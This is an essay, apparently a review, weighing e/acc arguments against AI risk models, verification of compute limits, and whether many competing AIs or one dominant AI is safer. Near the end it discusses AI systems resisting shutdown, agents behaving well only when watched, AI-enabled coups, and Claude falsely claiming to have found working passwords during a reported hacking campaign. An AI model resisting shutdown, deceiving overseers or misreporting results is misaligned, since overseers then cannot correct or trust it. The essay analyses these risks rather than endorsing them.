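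Simple models can work if people keep correcting them. *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* introduces a paper that combines research on "coarse graining", or describing a complicated system by a few summary quantities, with the ideas of the social scientists Herbert Simon and Charles Lindblom. Lindblom is best known for arguing that administrators "muddle through", making small changes and adjusting them as they go. Similarly, a thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the air. A regulator may only need to keep a chaotic system within limits, though the founders are right that nobody can predict its exact course.

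If nobody can foresee what a rule will do to society, the same is true of a new kind of AI. The founders treat this unpredictability as a reason to let firms go ahead, but it is at least as good a reason to keep mistakes small enough to correct.

Verdon argues more convincingly that governments adapt slowly because they don't fail as companies do. He told Hsu that companies with bad cultures go bankrupt while bad governments linger, and that letting countries die off as firms do would devastate the people who live in them. A footnote in the *Notes* suggests a remedy borrowed from the investor Balaji Srinivasan, in which "network states" with different rules compete for members and capital until several good models emerge. The founders also warn that whoever corrupts the top of a hierarchy controls everything below it.

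These are good reasons to keep officials from running the AI industry, but they don't show that officials should never forbid anything. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek himself accepted bans on certain poisons and limits on working hours as compatible with competition.

### Fisher's theorem

"Variance" is e/acc's word for the spread of differences among firms, ideas or organisms, and the founders support their preference for it with a theorem that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Stated exactly, the rate of increase in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness:

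(rate of change of mean fitness) due to selection = additive genetic variance in fitness

Fitness here is the rate at which a type multiplies. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its *additive genetic* part comes from the separate effects of the genes that parents pass on. The *Notes* state more loosely that fitness changes in proportion to the variance, and they omit the words "due to selection".

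To apply the theorem to an economy, suppose there are three equally common types of firm, which grow at 1, 2 and 3 per cent a year. Each type copies its own methods exactly, so all the variance counts. The mean is 2, the squared distances from it are 1, 0 and 1, and the variance is 2/3. If the types grow at 0, 2 and 4 per cent instead, the mean is still 2, but the squared distances are 4, 0 and 4. The variance is then 8/3, four times as large, so selection starts out four times as fast.

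| Growth rates of the three types | Variance (squared percentage points) | Initial yearly rise in the mean growth rate | Mean growth rate after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 per cent | 2/3 | 0.007 percentage points | 2.6 per cent |
| 0, 2 and 4 per cent | 8/3 | 0.027 percentage points | 3.7 per cent |

The founders are therefore right that selection needs variance, but selection also reduces it. After a century the fastest type makes up 87 per cent of the more varied economy, the variance has fallen by about three-quarters, and without new types the mean cannot exceed 4 per cent. This supports e/acc's call for constant experiment. It is also a problem for Verdon, who regards a large gap in AI capability as the greatest danger and wants many rival AIs to check one another, because selection left to itself tends to produce a dominant type.

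Fisher's equation covers only the change that selection causes. If a recession cuts every firm's growth by three percentage points, the mean in the example falls from 2 per cent to −1 per cent, while selection still adds 0.027 points a year. Verdon told Hsu that genetic variance is also a way of "hedging our bets" against a changing world. This argument is sound, but it is separate from Fisher's. A farmer who sows several strains of wheat may save part of the crop from a blight if one of them resists it, regardless of how much their yields differed before.

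The equation also leaves out harm to outsiders. A chemical plant that dumps its waste in a river saves the cost of treating it and may outgrow a more careful rival. Selection then raises the average growth rate of chemical plants while the fishermen downstream, who are not part of the population, lose their livelihood.

The most serious omission is the possibility that the whole population dies out. Fisher described how the shares of different types change in a population that survives. Suppose the type that grows at 4 per cent also has a small chance each year of destroying all three types. It would still rank as the fittest by growth until the year that happened.

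### The ruin objection

If each trial of a powerful technology carries an independent 1 per cent chance of ending everything, the chance of surviving 100 trials is about 37 per cent (0.99^100). The chance of surviving 500 is less than 1 per cent.

Large gains can hide this. If each successful trial also makes a world 5 per cent richer, the worlds that survive 100 trials end up about 130 times as rich as they started. The average across all the worlds, counting the dead ones as zero, is still about 48 times the starting wealth. Someone who looked only at the average would keep going, even though nearly two-thirds of the worlds are gone.

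The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real risk. At 0.1 per cent per trial, about 90 per cent of worlds would survive 100 trials, and e/acc's supporters generally think the danger from AI is smaller still. They may be right, but they need evidence about AI to show it, because markets do not reliably keep such risks low. Dean Ball, in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, writes that markets and legal liability often handle catastrophic tail risks poorly, and that this is a classic case for deliberate regulation. Liability deters a firm by making it pay for the harm it does, but no firm could pay for a catastrophe on this scale, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Ball is not hostile to the industry. Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, introduces him as the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Ball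 also fears that frightened policymakers will regulate too much.

Hsu put a mild form of the objection to Verdon in 2026. He suggested that the safety side would welcome as much variance as possible if it could minimize the risk of things going "very badly wrong for humans". Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade". He said that eliminating variance also eliminates the tail of the distribution, where disruptive innovation comes from, and leaves a system too rigid to adapt, which breaks when the world changes.

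Hsu, though, was asking about the catastrophes at one end of the distribution, and Verdon defended the breakthroughs at the other. Verdon's answer works only if no rule can remove the catastrophes without removing the breakthroughs as well. Sometimes that is true. Research on radioactivity led to both cancer treatment and the atomic bomb, and nobody in 1900 could have written a rule that allowed one and prevented the other. In other cases people can limit the damage without limiting the ideas much. Drug companies may investigate a huge range of molecules, but they first give a new one to a small group of volunteers at low doses. Regulators routinely accept this trade-off, even though it delays good drugs too and some patients die waiting.

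Verdon takes his examples from investing. He contrasts San Francisco's startup scene, where high variance yields huge returns, with Berkeley's more cautious culture, and says that people who keep their money out of the market are safe but never grow rich. An investor who backs a hundred startups can take chances on wild ideas because she can lose only what she put into each, but she would feel differently about a startup whose failure would also destroy the other ninety-nine.

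He also has his own reason to take ruin seriously, because he wants civilisation to last as long as possible. A civilisation that runs a 1 per cent risk of ruin per trial lasts 100 trials on average, while one that runs a 0.1 per cent risk lasts 1,000. He should accept a good deal of delay to make civilisation last ten times as long. His best reply is that standing still is dangerous too. That may be true, but he then has to compare the two dangers. He praises variance without making that comparison, and his answer to Hsu does not resolve the objection.

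### Would slowing AI need a world government?

Hsu argued that slowing AI would take a world government, since any country left out could race ahead. By this argument, that government would decide which AIs anyone could build, and the people running it could then control the rest of humanity. Verdon added that it would have to police "every ounce of compute" and every person building a computer in a basement, and would end up banning whole branches of knowledge. Hsu compared this to Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, in which people who have fought a war against thinking machines execute anyone who builds another.

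The argument is strongest at its end. A body with those powers would be frightening, and Verdon is probably right that it would attract people who want power for its own sake. The beginning is much weaker, because slowing the most advanced AI does not obviously require control of all computing. In the same interview, Verdon guessed that Mythos, a powerful model made by the AI company Anthropic, needs something like a megawatt of hardware to run. He also said that people can build only so many nuclear reactors to power AI chips. Few basements could hold equipment on that scale, so a limit on the largest data centres would not affect the person in the basement.

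Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that Buterin expects better algorithms to let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering any limit based on size. Verdon's company is aiming for 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. If it succeeds, it will have helped to create the conditions Verdon warned about, in which a dangerous AI might one day fit in a basement.

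Verdon is equally doubtful about treaties. When one of Hsu's colleagues asked whether China should also pause if America did, he replied that even if the two countries made a deal, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because the upside is too great. He rejects any comparison with nuclear weapons, saying that they are purely destructive while intelligence creates order.

Washington would be as tempted to cheat on an agreement as Beijing, but rivals can keep one without trusting each other if each has a good chance of catching the other cheating. Nuclear technology is also more like AI than Verdon allows, since it produces electricity as well as bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries run civil reactors while international inspectors check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. No world government enforces the treaty, and its record is mixed. North Korea withdrew and built a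 bomb, but nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes comparable checks for AI. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and developers would keep records that let inspectors match each snapshot to a declared training run. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. A country that already had enough untracked chips could still cheat for a time, but inspectors would not need to search every home computer.

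Interest in such limits now extends beyond e/acc's opponents in the safety movement. *Akash's Shortform* reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI, and has committed to verification research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*). *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026), whose tagline is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", presents pacing as a way to go faster.

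People can also slow AI without a treaty. On 3 November 2026, Frances reports, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 28 of which proposed bans or moratoriums. Companies may build elsewhere, so the effect on AI as a whole could be small. A country that was sure it was two years ahead of its rivals could also pause for a year by itself and still be in front. Hsu's argument is strong against a permanent ban with no exceptions but much weaker against a delay, which can be useful even if some people evade it. A government with a secret programme would have to hide its chips, electricity and staff, and would probably progress more slowly than it could in the open.

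### A few central rules, but none yet

Verdon told Hsu and his colleagues that he used to want pure decentralisation, with no central control, but now thinks some balance is important. Because so little information about society reaches the top, he argues, the top should exert only a little control in return. His example is the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, which he says sets a single "hyperparameter", a setting chosen before a system starts to learn. (The Fed also supervises banks in great detail.) He says governments might regulate AI in the same sparing way, but that no proposal so far has the right scope. For now, he thinks it best to have no regulation until people work out how the technology works.

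This is a change from the *Notes*, which called top-down control "doomed to failure", and it brings Verdon closer to Hayek, who preferred general rules to detailed orders. He also concedes more than he seems to notice. A cap on the size of training runs is a single number, and so is a tax on computing. By his own standard, either would be better than detailed rules on how companies test their chatbots. He therefore needs a reason to oppose a cap other than that it comes from the centre.

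He opposes early rules because no one yet understands the technology well enough to write them. That is a good reason for most products, since early rules can lock in a wrong guess. But if a technology might do irreversible harm, a mistake could do the most damage in the years before anyone understands it, and those are the years in which he wants no rules. He also doesn't say what people would have to learn before regulation could begin, or name a rule he would then accept, so his advice to governments is still the same as it was in 2022.

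## Does faster progress make civilisation safer?

E/acc's supporters respond to warnings of ruin by arguing that stopping progress is dangerous too, for three separate reasons: a civilisation that stops inventing may meet a disaster it cannot handle, patients may die waiting for cures that AI would have found, and a poorer society can afford less protection.

### The danger of standing still

Jezos and bayeslord make the stagnation argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, calling it "a recipe for catastrophic failure" to keep civilisation in a static equilibrium. A society that stopped inventing would still face asteroids, new diseases and shortages, but would have only its existing tools to deal with them.

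Natural disasters add little to this argument over a few decades. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. At that rate, delaying new protection by ten years would raise the risk of extinction by at most about one in 87,000. Deflecting an asteroid may not need advanced AI, since NASA changed the orbit of a small one in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it. Natural pandemics and shortages can kill a great many people, but humanity survived the Black Death.

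The argument works better for dangers people have created. A society that froze its technology today would keep its nuclear weapons and its ability to alter viruses, but could not invent better defences. If those dangers carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, humanity would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving about 690 years.

Jezos and bayeslord are therefore right about a permanent freeze, but few of their opponents want one. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares propose a global ban on advanced AI with no end date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even they seem to favour building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) after a very long delay. A delay exposes humanity only to the dangers that arise while it lasts.

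### The lives lost to delay

In his 2023 manifesto, Andreessen called it "a form of murder" when people die because the AI that would have saved them was delayed. A contributor to LessWrong's *what is up with e acc* describes the same view more mildly, saying that many in the movement equate people who want to slow AI with people who would ban penicillin.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, out of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. If AI could prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths, on average, as raising the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.75 percentage points. No medicine would spread that fast, and Bostrom expects clinical trials and slow distribution to hold back the medical benefits of AI systems just short of human level. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would be equivalent to raising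 the risk by less than 0.08 points.

The comparison with penicillin also assumes that AI is about as safe as penicillin. The doctors who first tried the drug risked the lives of patients who would probably have died anyway, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could kill people who never used it. The LessWrong contributor recognises this, and says that the accelerationists must think a rogue AI is so unlikely that the lives saved far outnumber the expected deaths.

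### What a rich society can afford

Andreessen also wrote that a technologically advanced society "improves the natural environment" while a stagnant one "ruins it". Plenty of evidence supports the general claim that wealth buys protection. Chile's 2010 earthquake released hundreds of times as much energy as Haiti's that year. About 500 people died in Chile, while estimates for Haiti start at around 100,000. The Haitian earthquake was shallower and closer to the capital, but Chile also had much stronger buildings.

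Wealth protected Chileans partly because their government enforced a strict building code. A country with the same income could spend none of it on stronger walls. The wealth argument therefore depends on people spending some of the new wealth on safety, and often on governments requiring them to.

### State risk, transition risk and the break-even point

A *state risk* accumulates for as long as people remain in a dangerous condition, while a *transition risk* comes with taking a particular step. Hikers camped under an unstable cliff who have to ford a river to reach safe ground face both. Every night under the cliff adds to the chance that a rock will hit them, so leaving early helps. The river is dangerous whenever they cross, and hurrying may mean that they miss a shallower place. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*,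 which uses the term "step risk" for what the philosopher Toby Ord later renamed "transition risk".

Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, since the missiles are there every year. Building the first superhuman AI is mostly a transition risk. If that AI would end the state risks once it arrived, then arriving sooner improves humanity's chances when

T × b > Δp

where T is the number of years saved, b is the yearly background risk of extinction, and Δp is the extra transition risk that comes from hurrying. Suppose b is 0.1 per cent and AI arrives ten years sooner. Humanity avoids about 10 × 0.1 = 1 percentage point of background risk. If hurrying makes the AI more than about 1 point likelier to kill everyone, it was a mistake.

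| Yearly background risk | Gain from arriving 1 year sooner | 10 years sooner | 50 years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 (natural disasters only) | 0.0001 points | 0.001 points | 0.006 points |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.1 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| 1 per cent | 1 point | 10 points | 39 points |

The figure of 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, but it is close to an estimate by Ord, a prominent writer who is worried about existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), his rough guesses for every existential risk except AI add up to about 9 per cent over the next century, or 0.09 per cent a year. His guess for AI alone over the same period was 10 per cent.

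Someone who thinks another ten years of safety research would cut the transition risk from 20 per cent to 10 per cent should wait unless the background risk is above about 1.2 per cent a year, which is more than ten times Ord's figure. An accelerationist who accepts Ord's figure has to believe that ten more years would lower the risk from AI by less than 1 percentage point. That could be true if the risk is already tiny, as most of e/acc's supporters think, if safety researchers can learn little until they have the real system to study, or if waiting would let a more reckless developer build it first.

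The rule favours e/acc by assuming that AI's arrival ends the background risk. If AI removed only half of it, each year saved would be worth half as much. Some of the background risk may also come from AI already in use, such as a system that helps someone design a virus. Bostrom thinks systems just short of human level could make the world more dangerous by spreading bioweapons or raising the stakes between rival states. That would be a reason to avoid entering that stage early and to get through it quickly once it begins.

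### When growth lowers the total risk

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who now runs an AI investment firm, have worked out when speed helps. In their simplest model the yearly risk of catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. Civilisation passes through every level once. The total risk it accumulates is

X = ∫ δ(A) / (speed at A) dA

and the chance that it survives for good is e^(−X). Moving faster reduces the time spent at each level, so it reduces X. Suppose a dangerous stretch carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and takes 100 years to cross. Then X is 0.1 and the chance of getting through is about 90 per cent. At twice the speed, the crossing takes 50 years and the chance is 95 per cent.

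People living through the acceleration might think it was making things worse, because the yearly risk would climb faster at first. In this model, the height of the peak in risk doesn't affect the argument for acceleration, since doubling the speed halves the time spent there too. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that a high enough peak would defeat the argument, but it fails only if the speed itself adds to the danger.

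In the same model, a civilisation that permanently stops advancing keeps its current yearly risk forever, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask readers to imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out two limits to this result, which might otherwise look like a proof of e/acc's case. Faster progress helps only if technology eventually makes the world very safe, and the simple model doesn't show that it will. If it doesn't, a catastrophe eventually happens at any ordinary speed. The result also applies only if every technology and safeguard that affects the risk speeds up together.

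They show how much balance matters with an example in which the yearly risk is A multiplied by x. A is the level of technology, and x shrinks as safeguards improve on a fixed timetable, following 1/(1 + t)², where t is time in years. If technology grows slowly, as the square root of (1 + t), the total risk is finite and civilisation may survive. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and survival is impossible. Laws and treaties might well keep to a fixed timetable, since better chips do not help legislatures pass bills faster. E/acc supporters want above all to speed up AI, and they want governments to hold off making rules, which is close to the unbalanced acceleration in the example.

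### Who buys the safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model expresses the wealth argument mathematically. A planner chooses the fraction x of possible consumption that people will enjoy and gives up the rest to reduce risk. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A, the level of technology, is now also the most that people could consume, and β is larger than α. If α is 1 and β is 2, a doubling of technology allows the planner either to keep the risk the same and let people consume 41 per cent more, or to keep consumption the same and halve the risk.

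A poor society spends most of its gains on consumption, because food and housing matter more to it than a small reduction in risk. A rich society gains less from another car and has a better future to lose, so it spends more on safety. The risk rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. If the value people place on extra consumption declines fast enough as they get richer, the risk falls quickly enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting indefinitely. Growth then brings the safer period sooner, and the expectation of a better future makes the planner more careful now.

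The planner in this model intervenes in ways that e/acc tells governments not to. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that she may ban risky production processes as well as fund services such as pandemic detection. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also finds that, across standard economic models, societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth as they get richer. Someone who relies on these models to defend growth should therefore expect and welcome stricter regulation of dangerous technology as countries get richer.

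Real countries also have no single planner. In a 2019 discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive a country to spend on dangerous weapons however rich it is. The Cold War fits this well, since the United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear weapons while they were getting richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could stop risk from falling. It considers a more pessimistic case, in which risk keeps rising with consumption but more slowly, and still finds cause for alarm.

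### When the danger lies in the step itself

The models so far concern state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conference slides (2025) also cover transition risk, such as the risk from building an AI "with unknown but immediate impact". In their model, the yearly risk depends on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, each new experiment is equally dangerous whenever people run it, so doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, and the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, because experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

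Stopping progress can reduce transition risk by preventing experiments that could kill people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that a good planner would respond to faster growth with more caution, so acceleration can lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. They call the effect ambiguous because they don't know ζ or how governments will behave.

For AI, ζ depends on whether a developer in a hurry skips anything important. If testing a model takes six months and a competitor is three months behind, the developer may cut the tests short, in which case the speed makes that advance riskier.

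In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This result favours growth over stagnation, but it also means that growth above that rate adds to risk. Their work therefore supports a conditional version of e/acc's claim, in which faster progress makes civilisation safer up to a point, if protection keeps pace and governments respond sensibly.

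### Has AI helped attackers or defenders?

If AI mainly strengthens defence, it reduces the background risk, and faster progress looks better. Results that researchers and companies published in 2025 show gains for both attack and defence, and AI has improved a good deal since.

In August 2025 DARPA, an American military research agency, finished a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws. Three months later Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers broke into only a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes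 claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

Attackers and defenders need much the same skill to find a software flaw. After that, an attacker needs one computer that still has the flaw, while a defender has to repair the software and get the repair onto every computer that runs it, including old hospital machines that nobody has updated for years. Better AI speeds up finding flaws much more than it speeds up installing repairs.

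The Virology Capabilities Test of April 2025 asked practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. Good laboratory advice helps people who make vaccines as well as anyone trying to grow a dangerous virus, though a test score does not show that a beginner could do either, even with the model's help.

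Companies that make DNA to order screen those orders for dangerous sequences. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft used AI to redesign known toxins, and the screening software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The defenders largely caught up because the researchers warned them privately before publishing and gave them time to act.

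These figures suggest that defenders benefit from AI when they get it early and have time to use it, which is a reason to care about the order in which people gain access as well as the speed of progress. The figures don't measure the risk of extinction or show whether attackers or defenders are ahead overall.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction people should accept in exchange for prosperity. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year people use it. He says the risk figures are "completely made up".

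People in the model should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, that threshold is 10. Jones puts the value in the United States today at about 6, because Americans act as if a year of life were worth about $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year. If the risk were 2 per cent, the threshold would be 5, which is already below 6, so people in the model should switch the AI off at once.

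How long they should continue at a 1 per cent risk depends on how quickly extra consumption stops mattering to them, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, however rich they already are. People should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have taken a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

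Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. He compares adopting it with never having it, and finds the largest risk worth taking:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10 per cent growth | 10 per cent growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ just above 1) | 35 per cent | 57 per cent | 93 per cent |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9 per cent | 29 per cent | 7.1 per cent |
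| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9 per cent | 26.5 per cent | 2.6 per cent |

When γ is 3, even infinite wealth is not worth a 3 per cent chance of extinction, so e/acc's promises of abundance justify less risk than they seem to. The medical advances it promises justify much more risk, because a longer life and an earlier death are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units". In his model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

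This too supports only a conditional version of e/acc. A person who expects AI to double the human lifespan, and who puts the risk at 10 per cent, should go ahead if the only alternative is never doing so. But people can also wait, and Jones acknowledges that delaying until the risk stops falling may be best. Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow a pause for safety work in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. After a correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code, some settings favoured a pause.

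### Whose lives count

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argues that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up progress, though he starts from a premise that e/acc's founders share. The stars could support an enormous number of lives, and their energy is going unused, so every year of delay in settling space loses a vast number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses less than 1 per cent of what a civilisation could achieve, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

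Verdon says he wants civilisation to last as long as possible and to spread beyond Earth. Bostrom's arithmetic applies to that goal even if one rejects utilitarian ethics, as Verdon does, because a delay of a few decades hardly matters to a civilisation that might last a billion years.

They matter a great deal to people who are alive now, most of whom will be dead by the end of the century. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes their side. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never, launching lengthens the average life whenever

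(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true of any risk below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current value each year, his formula implies that people should launch once it reaches about 19 per cent. After that, the harm from another year of ordinary deaths outweighs the benefit of lower risk, since 2.5 per cent of people die each year in his model.

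Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives can use a rule from Binder's model, which is to wait until the chance of success is growing no faster than the background risk of extinction. Ordinary deaths drop out of this calculation, because new people replace those who die. With the same rate of safety progress and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the launch point is a risk of about 0.9 per cent. The waiting times are very different:

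| Risk from launching today | Wait, counting only people now alive | Wait, counting only humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | 7 months |
| 5 per cent | None | 16 years |
| 20 per cent | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50 per cent | 9 years | 38 years |

Someone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent could therefore want to launch within the year or wait for a generation, depending on whose interests she counts. If safety research made slower progress, she would accept a higher risk at launch. If it reduced the risk by 3 per cent a year, even someone who cares only about survival should launch once the risk fell to about 3 per cent.

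One of Jones's results seems to contradict this. When he gives more weight to the future and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91 per cent. It rises this much because he compares AI now with no AI ever, and without AI every future generation would miss out on longer lives. If people only delay AI, later generations still live longer.

In his online introduction to the paper, Bostrom says he set aside the analysis that would count future generations, and stresses that a final judgement would need other factors too. He does not claim that only people now alive matter. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent". Häggström is 58, and on Bostrom's account older people have more to gain from an early launch, but Häggström would rather not take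 the gamble.

The paper's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop a system with human-level abilities quickly and then delay its full use for a few months or years. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest just after such a system exists, because they can then test it directly. E/acc supporters can cite the advice to move quickly, but Bostrom also wants developers to pause when their product is most valuable and be willing to act on what the tests show.

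He also gives e/acc some good arguments against clumsy pauses. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or exempt the armed forces and push AI research towards weapons. Chips and algorithms might improve during the pause, so that AI could leap ahead when it ended. He thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He judged that any developer's lead was only a few months at the time.

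## Many competing AIs or one: the dispute with safety researchers

The pause Bostrom considers least risky depends on one developer being far enough ahead to stop and take precautions. Verdon would rather nobody had such a lead. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is "a huge gap in capabilities". A company or country with much better AI than everyone else could build an accurate model of how other people think and use it to control them, even while they made their own choices. In Verdon's worst case, a world government keeps AI to itself and uses it to "engineer consent" for whatever it wants, so elections continue but no longer affect policy.

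Many safety researchers share Verdon's fear that a small group could use AI to seize power, but they disagree with him about the remedy. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how such a group could take over a country. Verdon wants so many people to have powerful AI that nobody can dominate the rest. His critics answer that this protects no one if the AIs escape human control, or if a few of the people who have them want to kill people.

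### How Verdon would close the gap

Verdon relies mainly on open models to spread power, and calls open source an imperfect but real way of doing so. A company that releases an open model publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy without permission. He also urges people to join "alternative labs". He is glad that Elon Musk's companies compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but he wants Musk to have competitors too.

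His third proposal is a "Second Amendment for AI", which he discussed with the magazine Reason in 2024. The American Second Amendment protects the right to bear arms, and its defenders often say that an armed population deters tyrants. Verdon wants a similar right to own computing power, and he wants the First Amendment extended to cover "synthetic speech", so that no central body can decide what AIs may say. Each person would own an AI that keeps learning from its owner and that nobody else controls. He expects a smaller gap in computing power than there would otherwise be, but not a supercomputer in every basement.

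A personal AI could be useful even if it were less powerful than a government's. It could check a contract, spot a false news story or repair the software on its owner's computer. It would protect its owner less against an opponent with a million times as much computing power, which is the case Verdon worries about most.

He also argues that a system with many centres is more reliable because it can lose one and carry on. He thinks that Anthropic's Dario Amodei is a good person, but says that less honest people could push him aside and take over the company. He adds that if each state merges with its AI laboratories, a few national AIs could fight enormous wars, while many smaller ones would have no reason to. But the Holy Roman Empire had hundreds of small states in 1618, when a war began there that killed perhaps a fifth of its people.

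How quickly anyone needs to close the gap depends on whether a leader can keep its lead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Mallaby sets out two views. In the first, a model good enough to write its successor starts a chain of improvements that no rival can catch. In the second, armies, governments and companies are so slow to adopt new models that having the best one matters less. Verdon's programme suits the second view better, since an open model a year behind the best would be a weak check on it if the first is right. But the second view also implies that there is less danger to guard against.

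### Why he trusts the machines

Spreading AI balances power among people only if each AI does roughly what its owner wants. Verdon gives two reasons to expect this.

Verdon says that current systems have "little to no interest in self-persistence". He compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes he leaves himself. Somebody starts the system, it reads its notes, does some work and shuts down. People fear death because ancestors who didn't fear it left fewer descendants, and Verdon thinks the doomers attribute the same fear to machines that don't share that history. He accepts that machines may become more interested in surviving. If they do, he says, people who talk of bombing data centres will give them a reason to fight, an example of his claim that fear of doom helps to cause doom.

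Safety researchers reply that an AI does not need a survival instinct to resist being turned off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee once it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if fetching coffee is its only goal. Verdon's own theory also makes his premise that AIs are indifferent to their own survival look temporary. He holds that whatever persists best will come to fill the future, and tells Hsu's colleague that "every system" does things that help it persist. If so, selection should eventually remove that indifference.

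His second reason is that markets reward useful AI. Nobody wants to buy a "nefarious singleton", he says, and a company that paid attention to its customers would not build one. Customers wouldn't want that finished product, but they will pay for an agent (an AI that carries out tasks by itself) that remembers last week's work, keeps going for days and finds ways around obstacles. Those abilities would also make a misaligned agent harder to stop. If such an agent behaved well whenever customers were looking, they couldn't avoid it as easily as one that deleted their files.

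### The Anthropic example

Verdon gave the interview within days of a confrontation that he regards as proof of his case. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company turned both models off for everyone.

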